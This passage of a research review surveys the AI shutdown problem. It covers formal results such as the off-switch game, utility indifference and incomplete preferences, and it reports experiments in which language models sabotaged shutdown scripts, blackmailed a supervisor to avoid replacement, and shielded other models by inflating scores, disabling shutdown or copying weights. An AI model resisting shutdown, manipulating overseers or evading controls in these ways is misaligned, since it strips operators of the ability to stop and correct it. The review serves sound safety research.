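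The theorems show that designers can be sure an agent will leave its button alone only if the agent breaks at least one of the conditions. Thornley looked for a condition that a useful agent could break safely and found no clear candidate, although he thought incomplete preferences were worth exploring as a design. None of this proves that any real system will tamper with its button.

### Do language models meet the conditions?

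The argument clearly doesn't apply to some programs. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind. It has no information about the people who could switch it off and no means of stopping them, so its goals don't affect whether it shuts down. A language model, by contrast, was trained on a great deal of text about computers and operators, and a harness can give it tools that affect both.

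An agent that spends hours fixing a large program also has enough foresight for Thornley's theorems to apply. They require an agent to look only one step ahead, and fixing the program already requires looking further.

Stable goals are less certain, because a language model takes most of its goals from instructions that change from one task to the next. But the argument requires only that a goal last as long as the task. Gunter and colleagues suggest that a language model in planning software such as AutoGPT might conclude that staying on is the surest way to finish its task. Such an agent would have a reason to resist shutdown during the task, though perhaps not afterwards.

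Language models fit the requirement of complete and consistent preferences least well. A model may choose differently when somebody rewords a question or adds another option. It also usually picks its words by sampling, which leaves some probability on almost any output, as Gunter and colleagues note. Thornley's agents reliably take the option they prefer, whereas a language model might interfere with shutdown on some runs and comply on others. The theorems are therefore a poor guide to how often a language model would resist, but operators can't rely on inconsistency that nobody designed to keep it from resisting.

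### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad accepts Thornley's mathematics but doubts that it supports the larger claim people use it to defend, that advanced AI could destroy humanity because nobody would be able to switch it off. He therefore limits the shutdown problem to cases where an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. In those cases, the agent must shut down on request and must not try to prevent the request. He drops the ban on causing a shutdown, since it might be good for an agent on course for catastrophe to encourage one.

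Under these terms, the chess-robot argument needs more premises. The robot has a single goal, but a real agent may have several, including respect for what people want, and staying on can serve one goal while damaging another. A catastrophe would also ruin many goals. Supporters of the argument must therefore show that the agent would still resist shutdown, either because it cares too little about people or because it cares enough about something else.

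Thorstad objects to the First Theorem that an agent might prefer to keep running and yet prefer to stop once somebody asks. His dog, for example, would rather eat something he has found than leave it, but drops it when asked. A request is also evidence of danger, because people seldom order an emergency shutdown without a reason. Suppose that continuing is worth 10 if all is well and −100 if it ends in disaster, while stopping is worth 0. The agent should then stop once the request raises its estimate of the chance of disaster above about 9%. Thornley argued that it would be hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that his dog doesn't always do what he wants either, but is not a threat to his life.

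In Thorstad's version of the model, a human may ask for a shutdown before the agent chooses what to do about the button, and his dog example concerns an agent that has received such a request. A defender of the original argument can reply that by then somebody has noticed the danger and decided to act, and that an agent that conceals the danger may never receive a request. Concealment would violate Thorstad's requirement that the agent not prevent requests, but an agent disposed to obey requests could still conceal the danger.

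The −100 in the calculation also assumes that the agent counts the disaster as a loss. But an off-switch is a safeguard for when training has failed, and an agent whose training has failed may not care about the disaster. Thorstad answers that an agent can be less than perfectly obedient without being anywhere near indifferent to catastrophe, and that anyone who expects such indifference should defend the assumption. That is a reasonable demand to make of an argument that catastrophe is likely, but it is less convincing as a reason to do without an off-switch, which can be worth having even if the failure is unlikely.

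Operators also need to stop systems in far less extreme circumstances. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, there was reason to stop them whether or not they threatened humanity. Thorstad is writing about arguments for existential risk, so his conclusions do not settle whether an agent would resist shutdown in an ordinary emergency like that one.

Developers could try to train agents to dislike tampering with their shutdown buttons, but Thornley doubts that they could trust the result. An agent trained not to block a button might learn to avoid only that form of tampering. The dislike might also be too weak. Suppose it lowers the value of disabling the switch in the original example by 3, to 6. Complying is worth 8, so the agent complies. If it later meets a task worth 100, with the other figures unchanged, complying is worth 80 and disabling is worth 96, so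 it disables the switch.

Thorstad thinks developers would need this special training only if the agent were already inclined to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. He also warns that some designs for solving the shutdown problem reduce performance, a "safety tax" that is justified only if the danger is real.

### Counting goals

Some researchers have tried to show that an agent is likely to resist shutdown without specifying its goals. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, whose 2023 paper Thorstad examines, assume that training is equally likely to produce any set of rewards that fits the agent's behaviour in training. The agent then enters a new situation, where it can shut down or move on to other unfamiliar states. If a set of rewards favours shutdown, swapping two of its values gives a set that favours a state the agent can keep returning to, provided the agent is patient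 enough. If ten such states are available, at most about one in eleven sets of rewards favours shutdown.

The result depends on treating all those rewards as equally likely, which Thorstad considers implausible. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one, because it has learned something about theft. Likewise, a model that has dealt with shutdown requests before may recognise a new one.

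*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, on which Krakovna and Kramar built. It argues that how an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about how it will behave with the values it has. Both objections seem right. Counting possible goals shows that training has to rule out a great many bad ones, but we have to study training itself to learn whether it does.

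### Small changes and "playing dead"

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna examine how far good behaviour carries over from testing to use. They model an agent moving between states, some of which count as safe because an agent that shuts down there cannot leave. They ask whether an agent that does not resist shutdown in one setting would resist it in a slightly different one.

One of their results covers agents that score close to the best possible on a known goal. Suppose every agent within a certain margin of the best score reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. In a sufficiently similar setting, every agent within half that margin will reach one in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, unless it "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but from which it can escape. Adding such a state may change the setting only slightly, yet an agent that used to shut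 down might then never do so.

Another result from Gunter and colleagues covers language models, which need not be maximising anything. It puts an upper limit on how quickly the probability of not shutting down can grow as inputs move away from those tested. This gives some mathematical support to Thorstad's expectation that good behaviour will generalise, but only over small changes, and an agent in use may meet large ones. Their definition also counts an agent as safe if it resists for a while, or improperly influences the decision to shut it down, as long as it eventually shuts down. In an emergency, damage could occur during that delay.

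These guarantees start from an agent that already shuts down in testing. Whether today's language models do so is a matter for experiment.

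## Designing a system that lets itself be switched off

Researchers have proposed several ways to remove an agent's reason to resist shutdown. One is to make the agent unsure what people want, so that an order to stop gives it useful information. Other proposals are to reward the agent for stopping, keep interruptions from distorting what it learns, leave it with no preference about how long it runs, make shutdown its main goal, or rank obedience above its task. The evidence for these designs is mostly proofs about idealised agents, plus a few experiments with small simulated ones.

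### Three conditions for human control

A successful design needs more than obedience, since an obedient agent can still avoid shutdown by keeping people from giving the order. In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey of Oxford University and Tom Everitt of DeepMind set three conditions, which make a useful yardstick:

- Obedience: if a person asks for shutdown, the agent shuts down, along with any agents it has created.
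- Vigilance: the person asks for shutdown whenever the information they have suggests that stopping would be better than letting the agent go on.
- Caution: shutting the agent down would not, on average, leave people worse off than some neutral baseline.

Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot whose goal is to keep people talking. It could break the obedience condition by opening a new chat window when a user tried to leave, or undermine vigilance by steering the conversation so that the user never asked to stop. The caution condition rules out an agent making itself so indispensable that a sensible person would not dare to switch it off.

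They proved that when all three conditions hold, people can expect to end up no worse off than in the baseline. The guarantee depends on the person as well as the machine, and it still allows some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, if the overall effect was good enough that a vigilant person would let it continue.

An agent can also stop at the right times without giving anyone control. Suppose the chatbot manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. It stops whenever they want it to. But if the users came to want the chatbot to obey them, it would still do the opposite of what they asked.

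### The off-switch game

The best-known design comes from a simple model that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues set out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The players are a human and a robot whose goal is to do what is best for her. The robot has a plan but doesn't know how much the human would value it. She does know, but she can't write down all her preferences for the robot to follow. The robot moves first and has three options:

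1. Act. It carries out the plan at once and bypasses the human, for instance by disabling its off-switch.
2. Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. Defer. It tells the human about the plan and waits. She either lets it go ahead or switches it off, which is again worth 0.

Suppose the robot estimates that the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −8. Acting without asking her has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. If she judges perfectly, she approves the plan when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −8, so deferring to her has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does best to defer to her and leave its off-switch working.

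An agent with a fixed task loses something whenever a person switches it off, but this robot loses nothing if the human judges perfectly, because such a human stops only harmful plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to that human is the robot's best choice whenever it thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad, and even a robot that is nearly sure of its plan gains a little by asking.

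Waiting for the human's decision benefits the robot only if that decision carries information about the value of the plan. If the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1.4, half of the 2.8 the robot could expect from bypassing the switch.

### People who make mistakes

Real people misjudge plans. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice at rate e, whether the plan is good or bad. She then approves a good plan with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring to her is worth 6 × (1 − e) − 3.2 × e = 6 − 9.2e. Acting without deferring is worth 2.8, so deferring is better only if e is below about 35%.

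A more confident robot tolerates far fewer human mistakes. If it is 95% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9.1 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 9.9e, where e is the human's error rate, so the limit on e falls to about 4%.

| Human error rate | Deferring, robot 60% sure (acting: 2.8) | Deferring, robot 95% sure (acting: 9.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| 5% | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 7.5 |
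| 50% | 1.4 | 4.6 |

A human who is right 80% of the time can therefore stop the unsure robot but not the confident one. This is a problem for a safeguard because a robot usually grows more confident as it learns about people's preferences, which gives it less reason to defer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some machines should ignore some people. They give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But the robot relies on its own estimates to decide whom to ignore. If it underrates its operator's judgement or overrates its own, it will ignore a competent adult too.

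A designer could make the robot less certain of what the human wants, which gives it more reason to wait for her decision. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot serves her best when its uncertainty matches the true uncertainty about her preferences. Doubt beyond that level makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

They also assumed that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) dropped that assumption and allowed any pattern of mistakes. In this version, the robot's choice depends on five quantities: the chance that the plan is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, how reliably the human judges good plans, and how reliably the human judges bad ones.

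Whether the robot defers depends on which kind of mistake the human makes. Suppose, in the original example, that a careless human approves half of all bad plans and wrongly stops a tenth of good ones. Deferring to her is worth 6 × 0.9 − 3.2 × 0.5 = 3.8, which is more than the 2.8 from bypassing her, so the robot still defers. If an overcautious human stops half of all good plans and approves only a tenth of bad ones, deferring is worth 6 × 0.5 − 3.2 × 0.1 = 2.68. That is less than 2.8, so on these figures the robot bypasses the human who is more likely to switch it off.

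*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who makes some random errors when comparing the options, and finds that a robot with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to her.

One reply is that blind obedience isn't always desirable. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Smitha Milli and colleagues that an agent can serve an imperfect human better by acting on what she really prefers than by following her literal instructions. This is a good argument for letting a capable assistant sometimes look past a badly worded request in everyday work. It is a weaker argument for letting an agent ignore an emergency stop, because people need one when the agent may be wrong about what they prefer.

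### Errors in the robot's design

The robot in the off-switch game has the right goal and a sound estimate of the odds. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if a programmer gets one of these wrong. The game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a machine learns what a person values from her behavior while trying to help her.

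In Carey's example, a safe action is always worth 1 to the human. A risky action is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on her preferences. There is a 10% chance that the robot's program contains a sign error. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth 54 when it is really worth −50.

The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human says, because it calculates that this action beats the safe one in either case. In 5% of all games, the result is a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human can expect to lose overall whatever she does.

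Adding an off-switch doesn't help. The faulty robot can learn from an order to stop which of two sets of preferences the human has, but it calculates that continuing is good under both. The same thing would happen in the worked example if a programmer told the robot that a bad plan was impossible, because the robot would then have to treat every order to stop as a mistake.

Carey then considered a robot with a hard-coded command that makes it shut down on request, whatever it calculates. The human can now ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot starts on the risky one. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route to its goal that avoids the point where she could stop it, she again faces an expected loss.

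An off-switch is for cases where other assurances have failed, so Carey argued that it should work even if programmers have made mistakes in specifying the robot's goals and beliefs. He proposed a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could check rigorously, in a system with a slight incentive to keep the module working. Supporters of the off-switch game can reply that a robot with broad enough uncertainty would allow for programming errors too. Carey answers that no practical machine can reason about every possible set of values and every possible world. His objection is therefore the most damaging one to relying on the game for a last-resort safeguard.

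### What the human does not know

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the plan. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave each player private information instead. In their example, a human wants to delete some files, and her AI assistant has obtained code to do it. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

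| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human must decide based only on her own version. With version 1.0, the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. With version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she approves it. The average payoff over the four combinations is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

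The human and the assistant do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code, which can crash the computer. This earns (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75 on average. The best assistant therefore bypasses the switch half the time, even though the human never chooses irrationally and both want the same thing.

An operator who sees an assistant skip its off-switch cannot easily tell whether the assistant has better information or bad goals. This is true even here, where the human gains from being bypassed and arguably nothing has gone wrong.

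Better communication can solve this problem if it is complete. Garber and colleagues proved that if one player can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make every decision. But giving the human more information, or opening a limited channel between the players, makes the best assistant defer less often in some games, even though it never lowers the shared reward the players can expect. These results cover a single decision with a rational human and no penalty for asking.

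### Agents that would rather not ask

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions whether the robot would value the human's answer. In an example he takes from Stuart Russell, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. In one version, the hotel's value to Alice could lie anywhere between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice will approve with 90% probability, and the hotel is then worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

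Asking gains only 0.5, and a little noise can cancel that gain. Neth imagines a poor connection that sometimes makes Rob hear "yes" as "no" or the reverse. On his figures, Rob would do better not to ask if this happened more than about 1.2% of the time, even if Alice made no mistakes.

Neth's other objection concerns a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, under which free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. The theorem covers agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs correctly. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free information because it might mislead them. Also, no computer can update correctly in every case. A sensible agent would allow for its own errors, and any chance of error means that in some situations it should decline free information.

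A designer might respond by not building risk-averse agents. Neth grants that this is reasonable but sees it as a significant drawback, since many people are risk-averse and may want their AI systems to be too. He shows that deference is not guaranteed, which is all he claims in his title, but not that refusals would be common.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledged that, in their game, the robot can learn about the plan's value only from the human's decision. They noted that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

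All of this work is mathematical. Neth notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to rules like maximising expected utility, so the results apply to those models only loosely.

### Paying for shutdown

In utility indifference, the designer gives the agent exactly as much utility for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. Stuart Armstrong proposed the approach in 2010, and Soares and colleagues studied it in their 2015 work on corrigibility.

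Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the agent, shutdown is worth S, and the chance that somebody presses the button is q. The agent's expected utility is (1 − q) × 10 + q × S, which equals 10 + (S − 10)q. The agent has a reason to prevent a press if S is below 10 and to provoke one if S is above 10, as in the earlier example where shutdown was worth 12. If S is exactly 10, the agent has nothing to gain from changing q.

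In Carey's model, a robot given too large a reward for shutting down did so whether or not its program was faulty, and the human got no work out of it. Designers would also have to reset a fixed reward for each task, since a reward of 10 is far too small for an agent whose task is worth 100. Utility indifference therefore bases the reward on the agent's own estimate of what continuing would be worth.

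Even compensating an agent exactly for the utility it loses when switched off gives it no reason to maintain its switch. Suppose the cable to the button breaks and repairing it would reduce the agent's utility by 0.1. The agent gets 10 if it leaves the cable broken and 9.9 if it repairs it, whether or not anybody later presses the button, so it doesn't repair it. If the cable were working but the agent could use the material for something worth 0.1, it would get 10.1 by tearing the cable out.

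Carey found the same fragility in his model. A robot that received equal reward for stopping or continuing accepted shutdown if avoiding the button meant a tiny loss, but avoided the button if that brought a tiny gain. He thought the gain was as realistic as the loss, since a robot might find another use for the switch's parts or computing resources.

Carey and Everitt explain that this happens because an indifferent agent plans as though nobody will ever press the button. It therefore doesn't prepare for a press, and it may create helper agents that ignore the button.

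Causal indifference, Jessica Taylor's 2016 variant, fixes this part of the design. The agent prepares for both a world where somebody presses the button and one where nobody does, and it treats the weight given to each as fixed. Suppose each world counts for half, and failing to stop when ordered scores −100. With a broken cable, the agent's score is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. If repairing the cable lowers the score in each world by 0.1, the total is 0.5 × 9.9 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 4.9. The agent therefore has a strong reason to fix the cable, but still has no reason to influence whether anyone presses the button.

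Neither version ensures that the human is vigilant enough to order a shutdown whenever she would want one. *Human Control* gives an example in which manipulating the human happens to help with the agent's task. Both kinds of agent manipulate her and obey every order she gives, but she sometimes fails to order a shutdown she would have wanted, so they leave her worse off on average than if they had shut down. The agents have no incentive to mislead her about shutdown or to keep her well informed. Both the scheme and these findings are theoretical.

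### Interruptions during training

Operators will often stop an agent while it is still learning, and the agent may learn to avoid its off-switch without ever planning to. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 10 for each outdoor job and 6 for each indoor one, and its supervisor cuts short half of the outdoor jobs, which then earn nothing. A robot that averages its actual rewards will value outdoor work at 5 and stay inside, where nobody interrupts it.

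In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked which learning methods are safe from this effect, a property they called safe interruptibility. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' description of the work, an interruption is an event that temporarily forces the agent to behave differently. Orseau and Armstrong proved that "off-policy" methods can still learn the best behavior for their original reward if interruptions are not too frequent. An off-policy method estimates how well the best behavior would do even while the agent is doing something else. The warehouse robot would therefore go on valuing outdoor work at 10.

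This keeps the operator's interruptions from distorting what the agent learns, but an agent using an off-policy method can still learn to disable the off-switch if doing so is part of the best behavior for the original reward.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) shows how easily such behavior can arise in small simulated agents. It trains an agent, the "child", under a supervisor, the "mother", then gives the child an action that disables her and ends her interruptions. In one test, the child frequently switched her off in all five runs of every training condition labelled "STOP". In the conditions that used correction, the rate at which it did so rounded to zero.

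The experiment's designers also calculated how much reward the child must get from serving the mother's requests before keeping her is worthwhile. In their simulated world, it was about 82% of the reward the child got from its own activity. The reward for serving her would therefore have to grow along with the child's other rewards, and a fixed reward for shutdown has the same problem.

### No preference about how long to run

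Two of Thornley's three theorems assume that an agent has complete preferences, so Thornley proposes avoiding the problem by training agents with deliberately incomplete ones. Such an agent would rank a trajectory, meaning everything it does from start to shutdown, only against others of the same length.

With this gap, the fact-finding agent has no preference between a short run with three facts and a long run with five. It still has none if the long run has six, whereas the extra fact would make an indifferent agent prefer the long run.

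Such an agent has no reason to give up facts for a better chance of a longer run. Suppose that if it leaves its shutdown button alone, it is equally likely to have a short run that yields three facts or a long run that yields five. Blocking the button would cut the chance of a short run to 1%, but the time this takes would reduce the yield of either run by one fact. An ordinary fact-finder would average 4 facts by leaving the button alone and about 3.98 by blocking it, so it would comply. If the long run yielded ten facts, it would average 6.5 by complying and about 8.9 by blocking, so it would block. Thornley's agent compares short runs with short runs and long runs with long runs. Blocking makes both worse, so it leaves the button alone however many facts the long run yields.

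However, the design shares a weakness with utility indifference. Although the agent won't make sacrifices to stay on, it may not make any to keep its switch working. If disabling the button happened to save time, so that both runs yielded one more fact, the same comparison would favour disabling it.

In 2024, Thornley and several co-authors tested a training method for this on simple agents that collected coins on small grids. The method reduced an agent's reward if it kept choosing runs of the same length, so an agent got the most reward by collecting coins well and varying how long it ran. The agents learned to do both, which shows that training can produce this behavior in a very simple setting with a few clearly separate run lengths. An agent doing office work would face choices that are far less clearly separated, and would need to apply the behavior to ways of influencing shutdown that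 never came up in training.

### Shutdown as the goal

The designs discussed so far try to make an agent tolerate shutdown. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson's "Shutdown-seeking AI" instead discusses agents whose goal is to be shut down. Conitzer's "Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI" (2026) develops the idea and traces an earlier version to 2016.

Conitzer proposes an agent whose primary goal is to shut itself down and whose secondary goal is to be helpful if it can't. Such an agent would do no work if it could shut down easily, so the designer makes shutting down difficult. A less capable system can't reach the off switch and gets on with its task, but one capable enough to be dangerous can reach it and switches itself off. Alternatively, people could promise to shut the agent down in return for good work.

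Conitzer would place the agent inside two nested sandboxes, or closed computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, with a simple, reliable shutdown button just outside it. The outer one is as strong as engineers can make it. An agent with any worrying ability should be able to use it to get out of the inner sandbox quickly. If developers fear that an agent might gain free access to the internet, for example, they could set up a web page that triggers a shutdown the moment the agent visits it. If they fear manipulation, they could set puzzles about other people's thinking that are easier than manipulating a real person.

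This design is attractive because it doesn't rely on people to notice the danger or decide to stop the system. Conitzer points out that if humans give the order, they must be able to judge the system well and be willing to act on that judgement. He thinks neither can be taken for granted, since people may be tempted to keep a useful system running.

He sets out four assumptions under which developers would never create a dangerous system. For every dangerous level of ability:

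- some lower level is enough to escape from the inner sandbox;
- developers will test a system between those two levels before they build anything stronger;
- that system will escape and press the button at once;
- people will then stop building stronger systems.

The conclusion follows easily from the assumptions, but Conitzer calls them "rather strong". Developers would have to foresee every dangerous ability and avoid sudden jumps in capability. The last assumption also depends on a human decision, which the design seemed to remove. After a system shut itself down, a company could strengthen the inner sandbox and try again until the safety valve no longer opened in time.

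The agent might also pursue its own shutdown in harmful ways. It could create other powerful systems to make sure it stayed off, or delay its shutdown while it rearranged the world to make its plan more certain. Conitzer therefore wants the goal to specify a quick shutdown with little effect on anything else, but how to specify that precisely is an unsolved problem. A system might also fail to reach its button for years, then suddenly succeed after people had come to rely on it.

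Another worry is that the agent would waste time on escape attempts. Suppose it values shutdown at 100 and an hour of useful work at 1. It should keep trying only while an hour's effort has more than a 1% chance of success, and a few failures might bring the chance below that. Conitzer expects that designers could arrange something like this. They would have to give shutdown a finite value, because an agent that put shutdown strictly first would keep trying as long as it had any chance of success.

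Conitzer offers an informal proof and no experiments. He suspects that current language models might not follow such goals reliably. For example, a model trained to complete every task it was given might put off shutting down until it had finished its secondary task.

### Ranking obedience above the task

A designer could also write the conditions for human control directly into the agent. Carey and Everitt considered an agent that pursues its task only in ways that satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution. Such an agent meets their standard by definition, but two of the conditions refer to what is truly good for the human. A designer who could specify that could build an agent to pursue it, and would need an off-switch much less.

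*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces those conditions with scores that a developer might be able to define or train. The agent has five separate goals, in order of priority: wait for the human's decision, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task. The higher goals are weighted so heavily that success at the lower ones can never make up for violating them.

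For example, suppose the task score runs from −10 to 10 and has a weight of 1. Avoiding irreversible effects has a weight of 21, telling the truth 22, and waiting 43. If the agent acts without waiting, its score for waiting falls from 1 to −1, which lowers its total by 2 × 43 = 86. The most it could gain on the other three is 2 × 22 + 21 + 20 = 85, so it waits.

Nayebi proved that an agent with suitable weights always waits for the human's decision in a one-round game with private information, however often the human errs. The agent also keeps its switch working and tells the truth. This removes a weakness of the off-switch game, in which the robot deferred only while it rated the human's judgement highly enough. Unlike utility indifference, it also gives the agent a reason to preserve its switch. Nayebi extended the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves.

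When an agent always defers, the human's mistakes take full effect. In the worked example, a human who erred 70% of the time would get 6 − 9.2 × 0.7 = −0.44 from an agent that always deferred, and 2.8 from one that acted alone. Nayebi's proof that people benefit therefore assumes a vigilant human, in Carey and Everitt's sense. The design can help her by providing honest information, but she still has to make the judgement herself.

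Nayebi also proved that no general procedure can determine whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever break the rules, though checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

In practice, developers would have to train the five scores, and the training would be imperfect. Nayebi's upper limit on the chance of a violation grows in proportion to the errors in the scores and in the agent's planning, and shrinks as the gaps between the weights widen. He considers the remaining problem ordinary machine learning: collecting enough data and ensuring that the scores hold up in new situations. Carey's objection also applies here, because an error in the score for waiting would weaken the safeguard people would need if the rest of the training had gone wrong.

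## Do current AI systems resist being shut down?

Some language models have prevented their own shutdown in experiments, and a few did so in most runs. The rates vary widely with the wording of the instructions, and most of the 2026 models tested stop almost every time if they can confirm that the order is genuine. Researchers still disagree about why models resist. The cause matters because an operator can fix a badly worded instruction far more easily than a model's preference for staying on.

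### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known experiments. Its researchers gave each model a series of simple maths problems on an isolated computer. Partway through, the model received a notice that requesting the next problem would shut down the machine. It could request the problem anyway and leave the series unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown script and carry on. The researchers counted how often each model managed to carry on.

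In the first results, from 2025, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in nine runs and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in three, according to Xataka On's *OpenAI Just Demonstrated That AI Systems No Longer Obey Unconditionally*. Adding the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down" cut o3's count to seven. With that instruction, OpenAI's Codex-mini still interfered in 12 runs and its o4-mini in one, while every Claude, Gemini and Grok model in the test complied.

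The full study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2026. It covered more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs, despite an explicit instruction not to.

Without any instruction about shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted it in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad reports that when the user asked the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the user told it to shut down even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% when the user gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

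Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a very different figure for Grok 4 from Thorstad's, with the rate rising from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. The position of the instruction probably explains the gap, since Thorstad's figures are for instructions in the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were consistently less likely to obey an instruction in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's message. This is awkward for developers, who would naturally put a permanent rule about shutdown there.

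Thorstad points out that this is one study of one task, in which no model could do significant harm, and that most of the resistance came from Grok 4. He thinks the results for the other twelve models might be evidence against widespread resistance. That is fair if the operator gives a clear instruction, but without one, o3 and GPT-5 would have resisted at their original rates.

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a later version of Palisade Research's experiment, in which a language model controlled a robot dog with the task of patrolling a room. Pressing a red button in the room, marked "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to keep the dog running, for example by changing the shutdown code. It did so in three of ten physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. An explicit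 instruction to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour in simulation but did not eliminate it. With only ten physical trials, the true rate on the robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

In both experiments, the model could alter the mechanism that was supposed to stop it. The robot dog would therefore not meet the EU's rules for emergency stops. A button that cut the power to the motors would have halted the dog whatever the model did to the code.

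### Blackmail and the protection of other models

In simulations that Anthropic published in 2025, a model could infer from a fictional company's emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, models could kill an executive by cancelling an emergency alert.

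Anthropic tested 16 models, and according to the programmer Simon Willison, models from every developer did harm in at least some cases when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Anthropic called its lethal scenario "extremely contrived". Google DeepMind researchers reported in March 2026 that results like these came largely from prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Kahn (2026) writes in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that scheming and sabotage fell to almost nothing without such language, which businesses almost never use in their own prompts.

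Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the Claude 4 models' misbehavior to gaps in their safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chat without tools. They think that Claude, in the unfamiliar role of an agent, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

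Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. The later models' scores are better evidence than Haiku 4.5's, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios much like the test and did not use those scenarios to train the later models. Sonnet 4.5 had the same kind of training as Haiku 4.5 and almost never resorted to blackmail, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

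Models have also interfered with the shutdown of other models. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, led a 2026 study that put seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to work at a fictional company. Each had to grade another model's work or manage the files holding that model's weights. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown, and nobody asked the model doing the job to prevent this.

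Kahn reports that all seven models acted at significant rates to keep another model from being shut down, by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good working history with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

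These are the highest rates from an invented setting, and a business should not expect to see them in ordinary use. But when Song's team ran the scenario in harnesses that companies use, Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied weights. Some companies also now have one model assess another's work, and an assessor that inflates scores could keep people from noticing a fault, which is the first step in a human stop.

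### What each explanation predicts

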